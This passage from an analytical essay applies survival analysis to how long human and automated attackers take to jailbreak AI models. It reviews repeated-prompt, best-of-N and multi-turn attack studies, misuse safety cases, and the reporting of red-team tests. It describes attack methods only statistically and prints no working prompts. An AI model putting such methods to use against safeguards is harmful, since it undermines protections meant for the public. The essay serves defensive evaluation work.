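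METR also found that, on a small set of real repairs to its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. Both groups were capable programmers, but the maintainers already knew the code. The firms that have tested OpenAI's models across several launches could have a similar advantage over equally skilled newcomers.

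## Automated attackers, whose every attempt is recorded

Explicit survival analysis of jailbreaks has so far appeared mainly in studies of automated attacks, probably because the software logs every query, including failures, and follows a stopping rule set in advance. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which an attack on a request ends when it succeeds or reaches a maximum number of queries. Researchers often publish only the share of requests that succeeded, so an attack that takes 500 steps can look as effective as one that takes a single step.

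### Sixty prompts, ten tries each

*Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) tested three small models on 60 prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that fails once may succeed later. Topol repeated each prompt word for word until the model complied or had been asked ten times, and used a larger model to judge the replies. The last column below gives the median that the survival figures actually support.

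| Model | Prompts with a bypass | S(5) | S(10) | Published median | Median from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 of 60 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 2 tries | over 10 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 31 of 60 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 2 tries | 6 to 10 |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 4 of 60 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 6 tries | over 10 |

On Llama 3.2, 54 of the 60 prompts never produced a bypass, so the true median was not reached, and the published figure of 2 can only be the median of the six successes. The Phi-3 Mini figure is also wrong, because 57% of its prompts still had no bypass after five tries. Llama 3.2 and Phi-3 Mini appear equally weak by their published medians, although Phi-3 Mini complied with five times as many prompts. The restricted mean avoids this problem. Based on the survival figures, it must lie between 9.2 and 9.6 tries out of ten for Llama 3.2, between 5.8 and 7.8 for Phi-3 Mini, and between 9.6 and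 9.8 for Qwen 3.

Every unsuccessful prompt stopped at ten tries, however likely it was to succeed with more, so the censoring was not informative in the statistical sense. This is a strength of the design. Topol calls the censoring "informative" in a different sense, correctly noting that a prompt that fails ten times is evidence that the model is robust.

Phi-3 Mini complied with 26 of 60 prompts in the first five tries and with five of the remaining 34 in the next five. Topol interprets the high early hazard as a "critical window" in which the safeguards weaken, and suggests closer monitoring or resetting the conversation. But if each try starts a fresh conversation, which seems to be the intended protocol, a given prompt has the same chance of success every time. The hazard would then fall only because the easy prompts succeed first and drop out.

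Stopping at the first success also makes the results sensitive to judging errors. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless replies, a perfectly safe model would have a survival of 0.90 after ten tries, the same as Llama 3.2's. Topol's judge disagreed with human labels on 17% of a test set. That figure includes both harmless replies that were flagged and harmful ones that were missed, and it comes from other data. It therefore doesn't show that the six bypasses were false, but a person should have checked them.

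### Restricted mean jailbreak discovery

*Helpful to a Fault* applies similar methods to larger models working as agents. The researchers used 176 prompts, four versions each of 44 harmful tasks, and their software tried up to ten strategies per prompt. They plot a discovery curve, D(s) = 1 − S(s), which is the share of prompts with a bypass within the first s strategies. They add up the curve's ten values to get the restricted mean jailbreak discovery. This equals the average score per prompt when success with the first strategy scores 10, success with the tenth scores 1, and no success scores 0.

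Suppose attackers get past two models on half of the prompts, always with the first strategy on one model and always with the tenth on the other. Both have a success rate of 50%, but their scores are 5 and 0.5. However, the score combines how often attacks succeed with how soon, so a model on which 10% of prompts succeed immediately gets the same score, 1, as a model on which every prompt succeeds with the tenth strategy. Most developers would care about that difference, so the curve should appear alongside the score.

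In this study, the share of prompts with a bypass within ten strategies was about 85% for Qwen3-Next, 68% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 60% for Gemini 3 Flash, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures are averaged over prompts with and without hints about which tools to use. The discovery measure and smaller numbers of strategies give a similar order. The confidence intervals around the curves may be too narrow, because they treat the 176 prompts as independent. If the four versions of a task always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 44 independent cases and the intervals should be about twice as wide.

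The researchers also used these data to estimate how the attacker's language affects the hazard. Their Cox model gives every harmful task its own baseline hazard, so it compares languages only within a task. This largely prevents easy tasks that drop out early from distorting the hazard ratio, as skilled attackers did in the earlier comparison of two safeguards. On Qwen3-Next, the hazard in Telugu was estimated at 0.44 to 0.74 times the hazard in English, while on Gemini 3 Flash the hazard in Urdu was estimated at 1.18 to 2.08 times the hazard in English. Five of the 18 intervals excluded a ratio of 1, compared with about one expected by chance alone. An organiser whose red teamers each attacked several systems could use the same model with a separate baseline for each person.

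### Lower bounds for rare failures

If a model rarely gives an unsafe response, nearly every prompt is censored and even the median is out of reach. Davidov and colleagues aim for something more modest. For each prompt x they calculate a lower bound L(x) on the number of responses up to and including the first unsafe one, and they want

P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 0.9

for a new prompt X. This requires only the early part of the survival curve, where the first tenth of failures occur.

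The method first trains a model to predict, from the text of a prompt, how many responses it would take to reach a given chance of failure. Because these predictions may be poor, conformal calibration then checks them on fresh prompts. If the predicted 10% points turn out to be too high for 15% of those prompts, the method uses a lower point, such as the predicted 6%, until the estimated error rate is no more than 10%. This limit on the error rate is guaranteed, apart from a margin for the size of the calibration sample, however bad the original predictions were. Bad predictions still make the bounds less useful, because a bound can be correct but uninformative, as a bound of one response would be.

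Checking a bound of 1,000 can take 1,000 responses to a single prompt, so the tester has to ration them. The calibration uses only prompts whose sampling limit reaches the bound, so responses to a prompt would be wasted if the limit were set halfway. For each prompt, the tester decides at random whether to sample up to the bound or skip it. If a prompt had a one-in-four chance of being selected, any error found on it counts four times, to represent similar prompts that the tester skipped.

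Large weights make the estimate noisy. Davidov and colleagues therefore choose the selection probabilities πᵢ to minimise the average of 1/πᵢ, subject to

Σ fᵢπᵢ ≤ B,

where fᵢ is the number of responses needed to check prompt i and B is the total budget. The solution makes πᵢ proportional to 1/√fᵢ, unless that would exceed 1. A prompt that needs 100 times as many responses as another is thus a tenth as likely to be selected, but still uses ten times as much of the budget on average.

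The test used 99,442 sentence openings, which a small Llama model completed about 30 million times while a classifier checked for toxic language. The optimised allocation kept the share of correct bounds close to 90% at every budget tested. A simpler allocation produced unstable and invalid bounds when the budget was small.

The 90% figure is an average over prompts drawn from the same source as the calibration set. It may not hold for a selected group, such as the prompts with the highest bounds. That may be acceptable when the concern is ordinary users who come across toxic text by accident, but an attacker looks for prompts where the bound fails.

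In *How Many Iterations to Jailbreak?* (2026), Feldman and Romano, two of the same researchers, study conversations of several turns and allocate the test budget dynamically. In a follow-up, *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) adapt the allocation to tasks that arrive one at a time and calculate upper bounds on how many steps an AI agent needs to succeed. They explain that treating every unfinished run as longer than its bound makes the bounds too cautious, while ignoring the unseen errors makes them too low. Their method again uses random draws with known probabilities. These probabilities can depend on the results of earlier tasks, but the draw can't depend on how the current task will turn out.

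Organisers could use the same idea with people. When a 40-hour limit expires, they could randomly choose a quarter of those still working and pay them for another 40 hours. If those chosen kept working, the Kaplan-Meier curve would be valid up to 80 hours, because the attempts stopped at 40 hours would have been picked at random. This would cost a quarter as much as extending everyone, but the estimate would be less precise after 40 hours.

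### Power laws over repeated tries

When a program makes many tries at each prompt, the share of prompts without a success often falls as a power of the number of tries. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, point out that this is puzzling, because the chance of repeated failure on a single prompt falls exponentially. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance that k independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^k.

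Their explanation is that p differs between prompts. Suppose its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that k tries all fail is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1),

which is 10% after nine tries and 1% after 99. A typical prompt with p = 0.5 has only a 0.2% chance of failing nine times, so the prompts that remain are mostly those with p close to zero. This is the gamma mixture again, with tries instead of hours and prompts instead of attackers.

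Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average share of failures follows a power law k^(−b) if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), and that the converse holds under mild conditions. Their result is for the negative logarithm of the average success rate, which nearly equals the share of failures once that share is small. A smaller b means more prompts with very low success rates and a slower decline.

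The theory fits earlier data on 159 HarmBench prompts. Success on each prompt followed the exponential pattern, and the averages for several leading models followed power laws, but Llama 3 8B's average failure rate fell faster than any power law. The attack succeeded on every prompt against that model within the allowed number of tries, so no group of very resistant prompts slowed the decline.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the same idea for forecasting. They assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1, and estimate its parameter α, which plays the role of b. If F(n) is the share of prompts without a success after n tries, their forecast is

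F(N) ≈ F(n) · (n/N)^α.

If 20% of prompts have not yet succeeded after 100 tries and α = 0.4, about 8% should still not have succeeded after 1,000. Predictions of the success rate at 1,000 tries, based on 100 tries per prompt, were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline.

They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of tries grows. One attack on GPT-4.1-mini had a lower success rate than another on the first try but a higher one by the fifteenth. For example, suppose one attack always works on 30% of prompts and never on the rest, while another has a 10% chance per try on every prompt. After ten tries, the first has still succeeded on only 30% of prompts, but the second has risen from 10% to about 65%. A success rate is therefore incomplete without the number of tries, just as a count of bypasses is incomplete without the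 hours worked.

Forecasts much further ahead, like cure models, have trouble telling slow cases from impossible ones. A prompt with a success rate of one in 1,000 has a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row. The shape of the curve can also change with the attack. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) find that success grows slowly, at a polynomial rate, without prompt injection and exponentially with it.

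### From programs to people

These power laws describe differences between requests, not between attackers. A program that repeats independent tries at one request has a constant hazard per try, so its time to bypass has no heavy tail. The tail appears only in the average over many requests, and its exponent depends partly on which requests the researchers chose.

Even automated tries are not always independent. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that three models gave mostly safe responses on the first turn, but that the share of safe responses fell as low as 15% in longer conversations. Treating each turn as an independent try with the same odds as the first would badly underestimate the risk later in a conversation.

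Some automated attackers also adjust to the responses they receive. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, AI attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time when only their first turn counted, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time over 15 rounds. Extra tries, rather than adaptation, could explain much of that increase, since a fixed 1% chance per round would already give 14% over 15 rounds. The study has better evidence that attackers differ. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, where the maximum possible was three times as many.

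The forecast from 100 tries to 1,000 works because the thousandth try has the same chance of success as the first. This is less true of people, who learn from earlier tries but may also get tired or run out of ideas, so the forecast could be too low or too high for them.

A hundred copies of a program making independent tries at a prompt are equivalent to one copy making a hundred times as many tries. This equivalence doesn't hold for people who share findings, because their tries aren't independent.

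Davidov and colleagues require a limit fixed in advance, which is the hardest condition to reproduce with people. Red teamers who choose their own hours tend to continue when an attack seems close to working and give up when it doesn't.

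## Using attack times in risk estimates and safety cases

A developer that has estimated how long attackers take to get past a safeguard must still decide whether that is long enough. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* frames this as choosing a measure of safeguard strength and setting thresholds on it for a given level of risk. It introduces *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which works through one answer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level.

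### From hours to harm

Clymer and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The novice has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and needs at least two weeks of work to have any chance of succeeding. Experts write harmful requests that such a person would make, and red teamers try to get the assistant to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards).

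Each red teamer produces a curve of requests answered against time spent evading the safeguards. Banning red teamers' accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer instead adds time to their curves for each ban they would have received. The added time is based on how long a separate team takes to get around the account checks. The developer then combines the curves and extrapolates them.

The expected harm per year is

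R = N · H · ∫₀^∞ p(t) w(t) dt,

where N is the number of attempts per year and H is the average harm per success. The function w(t) is the distribution of time that attackers are willing to invest, and p(t) is the probability that an attempt succeeds after an investment of t. The developer calculates R once for a world without its assistant and once for a world with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift, the harm that the assistant adds.

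Experts estimate N, H, w(t) and the success curve without the assistant. They also use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate p_pre(t), the curve for an assistant with no safeguards. Red-team data enter only in the last step, which turns p_pre into the curve for the safeguarded assistant, p_post. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days. If getting them past the safeguards takes an extra E(r) days, then

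p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

The attacker makes the same progress as with an unprotected assistant, but later. Suppose the safeguards add two days of evasion to every three days of work. An attacker willing to spend 40 days then gets only as far as they would have in 24 days with an unprotected assistant. If p_pre is 6% at 40 days and 2% at 24 days, and the chance of success without any assistant is 1%, then 100 such attempts a year would produce six successes with an unprotected assistant, two with a safeguarded one and one with no assistant. The safeguarded assistant therefore adds one success a year. The developer multiplies that by H and compares the result with its threshold.

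*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) also reports the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it. This ratio would be 2 here. Calculating it doesn't require estimates of N and H, but it doesn't show whether the doubled risk is large or small.

The model assumes that attempts are independent, that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that all can be made conservative. Independence seems the hardest to defend, because one person can publish a jailbreak that everyone can use. Clymer and colleagues simulate this case by having a universal jailbreak suddenly make the safeguards useless. With their example numbers, risk takes three months to pass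 the threshold, and the developer has promised to respond within one month. The developer has this margin because attempts take weeks or months. The paper leaves open how to handle harms that need only a few days or a few requests.

### Red teamers who did not finish

A red teamer who quits after 40 hours without a single answer has a curve that is flat at zero, but the model also needs an estimate of what would have happened later. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that this extrapolation is difficult and don't specify a method. They recommend running the tests continuously during deployment, perhaps as a bounty programme. This is sensible because 40 hours of data can fit both a model in which nearly everyone succeeds by 400 hours and one in which 40% never succeed. But a developer still has to choose an extrapolation method before launch. The most cautious choice is to assume that everyone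 who quit was about to succeed, which for the ten red teamers in the first section means 80% success by 40 hours instead of the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 49%.

They also suggest dropping paid red teamers who do much worse than the others, to keep the rest motivated. This is informative censoring, because it removes people for being slow. It probably makes the safeguard look weaker than it is. That is acceptable in a safety case, but it would bias a comparison between two safeguards if only one test dropped slow red teamers.

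A developer who replaces E(r) with its average can make a much larger error. In the earlier example of five specialists and 95 slower attackers, the mean time to bypass is 1,900 hours. Treating that as a fixed delay implies that nobody gets a first answer in under 1,900 hours, although 42% of these people would have one within 1,000. Clymer and colleagues define E(r) as a random variable, so their model allows for such differences. To preserve them, the developer should calculate the risk separately from each red teamer's curve and then average the risks, because averaging the curves first would hide the fast attackers.

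### Ten thousand attempts

Suppose 10,000 people each attack a system once, with the same mix of specialists (5%, mean 10 hours) and slower attackers (95%, mean 2,000 hours). The next table shows the expected number who get past the safeguard, depending on how long each person tries. It also shows the predictions of two constant-hazard models, one using the pooled estimate of 561 hours from the earlier 40-hour test and the other using the true mean of 1,900 hours.

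| Hours per attempt | Expected bypasses | Predicted from 561 hours | Predicted from 1,900 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 363 | 177 | 52 |
| 40 | 679 | 688 | 208 |
| 100 | 963 | 1,630 | 513 |
| 1,000 | 4,240 | 8,320 | 4,090 |

When attempts last 10 hours, the true mean predicts only a seventh of the actual number of bypasses, so measuring the mean more precisely would not help. Specialists account for 316 of the 363 bypasses but contribute only half an hour to the mean of 1,900 hours.

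The pooled estimate is about right for 40-hour attempts because it came from a 40-hour test. It predicts half the true number of successes at 10 hours and twice the true number at 1,000 hours, where it implies 83% success instead of 42%. By 1,000 hours, the true mean gives a good estimate because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the slow group, whose mean is close to 1,900 hours.

A developer worried about large numbers of casual attackers needs an accurate estimate of the first few hours of the survival curve. This requires many red teamers, but they don't have to work for long. If the worry is a few very persistent attackers, the developer needs to estimate the later part of the curve, which requires long attempts.

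Average effort isn't enough to describe the attackers either. If 99% of the 10,000 attackers give up after one hour and 1% work for 901 hours, the average is still 10 hours, but the expected number of bypasses falls from 363 to 91, and the 100 persistent attackers produce 39 of those 91. The shape of w(t) can matter as much as the red-team data, and it comes from expert judgement.

A mean is adequate in some cases. If all attackers have the same constant hazard, the mean determines the whole survival curve. The pooled estimate also works when real attackers give up at about the same point as the red teamers did, or when an organisation keeps hiring new people until one succeeds, as in the earlier example.

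All the numbers in the table describe bypasses, not harms. An attacker who gets past a safeguard still has to use the answers to cause harm, and the rest of the risk model has to account for that step.

### How much testing a low-risk claim needs

Suppose a developer expects 1,000 attempts a year of 10 hours each and will tolerate an average of five bypasses a year. The probability of a bypass within 10 hours must then be at most 0.5%. To show this with 95% confidence, about 600 red teamers would have to work 10 hours each without success, assuming they are as skilled as the real attackers. That is 6,000 hours, more than the estimated total for Anthropic's first bounty programme.

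Sixty people working 100 hours each would give the same exposure, but would be a good substitute only if the hazard is constant. If 1% of attackers are specialists, a random group of 60 has a 55% chance of including none.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, finds a similar limit for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test prompts. A clean result on a modest-sized benchmark can be strong evidence about common harms, but current benchmarks are several orders of magnitude too small to give strong evidence about rare, catastrophic ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that finding no problem does not mean the risk is low, particularly if the red team had limited access or resources.

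Clymer and colleagues reduce the amount of testing needed by using a red team stronger than the attackers. Their safety case requires red teamers to be more competent on average than novices and to have at least the same resources. But being better on average may not be enough. Suppose every red teamer has a constant hazard and a mean time to success of 500 hours. The mixed population's mean time is almost four times as long, and its median is also much longer. Yet only 2.0% of these red teamers would succeed within 10 hours, compared with 3.6% of the mixed population. For short attacks, the red team has to be at least as good as the fastest attackers the developer is worried about.

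The model also covers only one assistant at a time, while attackers can choose among several. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that someone refused by one AI model will probably try another. If a rival model is equally capable and its safeguards can be broken for $58, the success curve without the developer's assistant is already high. The assistant then adds little risk, regardless of how strong its own safeguards are.

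### When two results are comparable

Most published tests report attack success rates instead of times. An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which an attack worked. If an attacker gets n tries at each request, this rate is 1 − S(n), which gives one point on a survival curve. Comparing one system's rate after one try with another's after 100 therefore compares different points on two curves.

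Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under an old one. They say a comparison of rates is meaningful only if the rates estimate comparable quantities, which they call conceptual coherence, and are valid measurements of those quantities.

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first method was scored on the best of 392 responses per request, and the second on a single response. A request with only a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the two figures can't show which method is better. In their own experiment, they put 160 unmodified requests to a small Llama model 50 times each. At least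 one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests, so a new attack method that uses many tries should have to beat plain repetition.

Some of those 160 requests were hardly harmful. Of ten political requests meant to break OpenAI's rules, Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one a clear violation. If a test includes requests the model is allowed to answer, the time to bypass will look very short for reasons unrelated to the safeguard.

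Errors in judging the answers can also create a false difference between systems. If a share α of attacks truly succeed, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of true successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. In one of their examples, half of all attacks truly succeed on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge's TPR and FPR are 90% and 30% on one system, and 76% and 16% on the other. They therefore recommend reporting judge errors separately for each system and attack method.

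Estimates of how many tries a bypass takes depend on how success is judged. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight automated judges to the same 1,040 responses from two Llama models. A human annotator found success rates of 4.2% and 5.0% for the two models, a negligible difference. One judge gave 4.4% and 1.9%, and another gave 3.5% and 7.7%, so a researcher's choice of judge could determine which model looked safer. The threshold for success also mattered. With a judge that scored harm from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above gave an overall rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. If every try had the same chance of success, the stricter threshold would raise the mean number of tries needed for a bypass from 22 to 77. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm.

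The instructions given to attackers matter too. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, in which the time allowed ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks. It also reports 22,500 simulated attacks using 45 sets of instructions. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they defined the harm explicitly. The attackers were AI models, so the effects on people could differ, but the result is a good reason to publish the instructions.

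Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming from their conditions if it only aims to show that a weakness exists. One bypass is enough to show this, however long it took. The conditions apply when someone uses the result to rank systems or estimate a risk.

### What a test report should contain

To use a human red-teaming test in a risk model, other researchers would need the following information.

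| Information | Use |
|---|---|
| Active hours and queries for each person | Shows how many people tried for how long, which totals hide |
| Outcome for each person, including failures | Makes a survival curve possible |
| Reason for stopping | Helps in judging whether the censoring is informative |
| Prior knowledge | Reveals work done before the clock started |
| Tools and access | Shows which real attackers the person resembles |
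| Success rule and judging errors | Defines what the time measures |
| Survival curve with its interval | Gives the chance of a bypass for any effort within the test |
| Share of successes from the top few people | Shows how far results depend on them, if people can succeed repeatedly |

The entry for red teamer G in the first section was "20 hours, stopped". A fuller entry might be "20 active hours, 800 queries, no bypass, left for other paid work, two earlier tests of this developer's models, used own scripts". Most of this takes a minute to write down at the time but is very hard to recover a year later. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly found that researchers often can't correct problems with success rates afterwards unless they logged their data in great detail.

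AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a broader, five-step framework. Developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, document evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is sufficient. AISI considers it valuable to name the attackers in the first step. This is essential for time to bypass, because the attackers' likely effort determines which part of the curve to measure. The table of attempts would belong in the third step, where AISI also recommends that outside parties gather or assess evidence.

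FAR.AI's technical report is a good example of how to report automated tests. Timm and colleagues publish their cost formula, their success thresholds and their graders' error rates by model and domain. They also show how much the results depend on their choices. Grok 4.5's median cost across domains ranges from $122 to $925 depending on the number of requests in the first quick trial, but the order of the models never changes. A test with human red teamers could show how much its results depend on the definition of success by reporting the survival curve under two or three success rules.

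Wan et al. and Chouldechova et al. each make four recommendations, mostly about defining success and checking the judge. Neither list includes hours worked or reasons for stopping, presumably because both papers are about success rates. Those two items are the most important additions for estimating time to bypass.

### Objections to publishing more

Individual records could identify people. In a team of four, colleagues would recognise the one person with ten years of experience who succeeded after six hours. Organisers can reduce this risk by giving times in bands, such as 5 to 10 hours, and describing experience in broad categories. Analysts can still fit a survival curve to banded times with the interval-censoring formula used for hacked websites. Even these less detailed records may reveal too much about very small teams, so the organiser could give the records to an institute such as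 AISI and publish only the curve.

Better records also cost money, though usually not much compared with the test itself. The survey that Sharma and colleagues used to estimate hours cost $3,450, much less than the programme's rewards. Asking people why they stopped would add little to that. Paying ten people $100 an hour to continue for up to 40 hours each would cost more, up to $40,000. A developer that can't afford this can still record when and why people left.

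The most serious objection is that publishing the results could help attackers. A survival curve shows which system is easiest to break, even though it contains no instructions, and details of the tools used could hint at a method. Publishing a very short time might also increase the number of attempts, which Clymer and colleagues assume is fixed in their model. Feffer and colleagues found that some researchers withhold their instructions to prevent misuse.

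Developers can delay publication until they have fixed the weakness, and they can describe tools by type. FAR.AI sent its full report to frontier companies before release, published a redacted version, and offers the full version on request to governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers. AISI suggests that developers post their justification publicly, redacted if necessary. The public version could nearly always include hours, outcomes and reasons for stopping, because readers can learn little from them about how an attack works. If a weakness can't be fixed quickly, even the attack time is sensitive, and developers can reasonably restrict it to trusted reviewers for a while.
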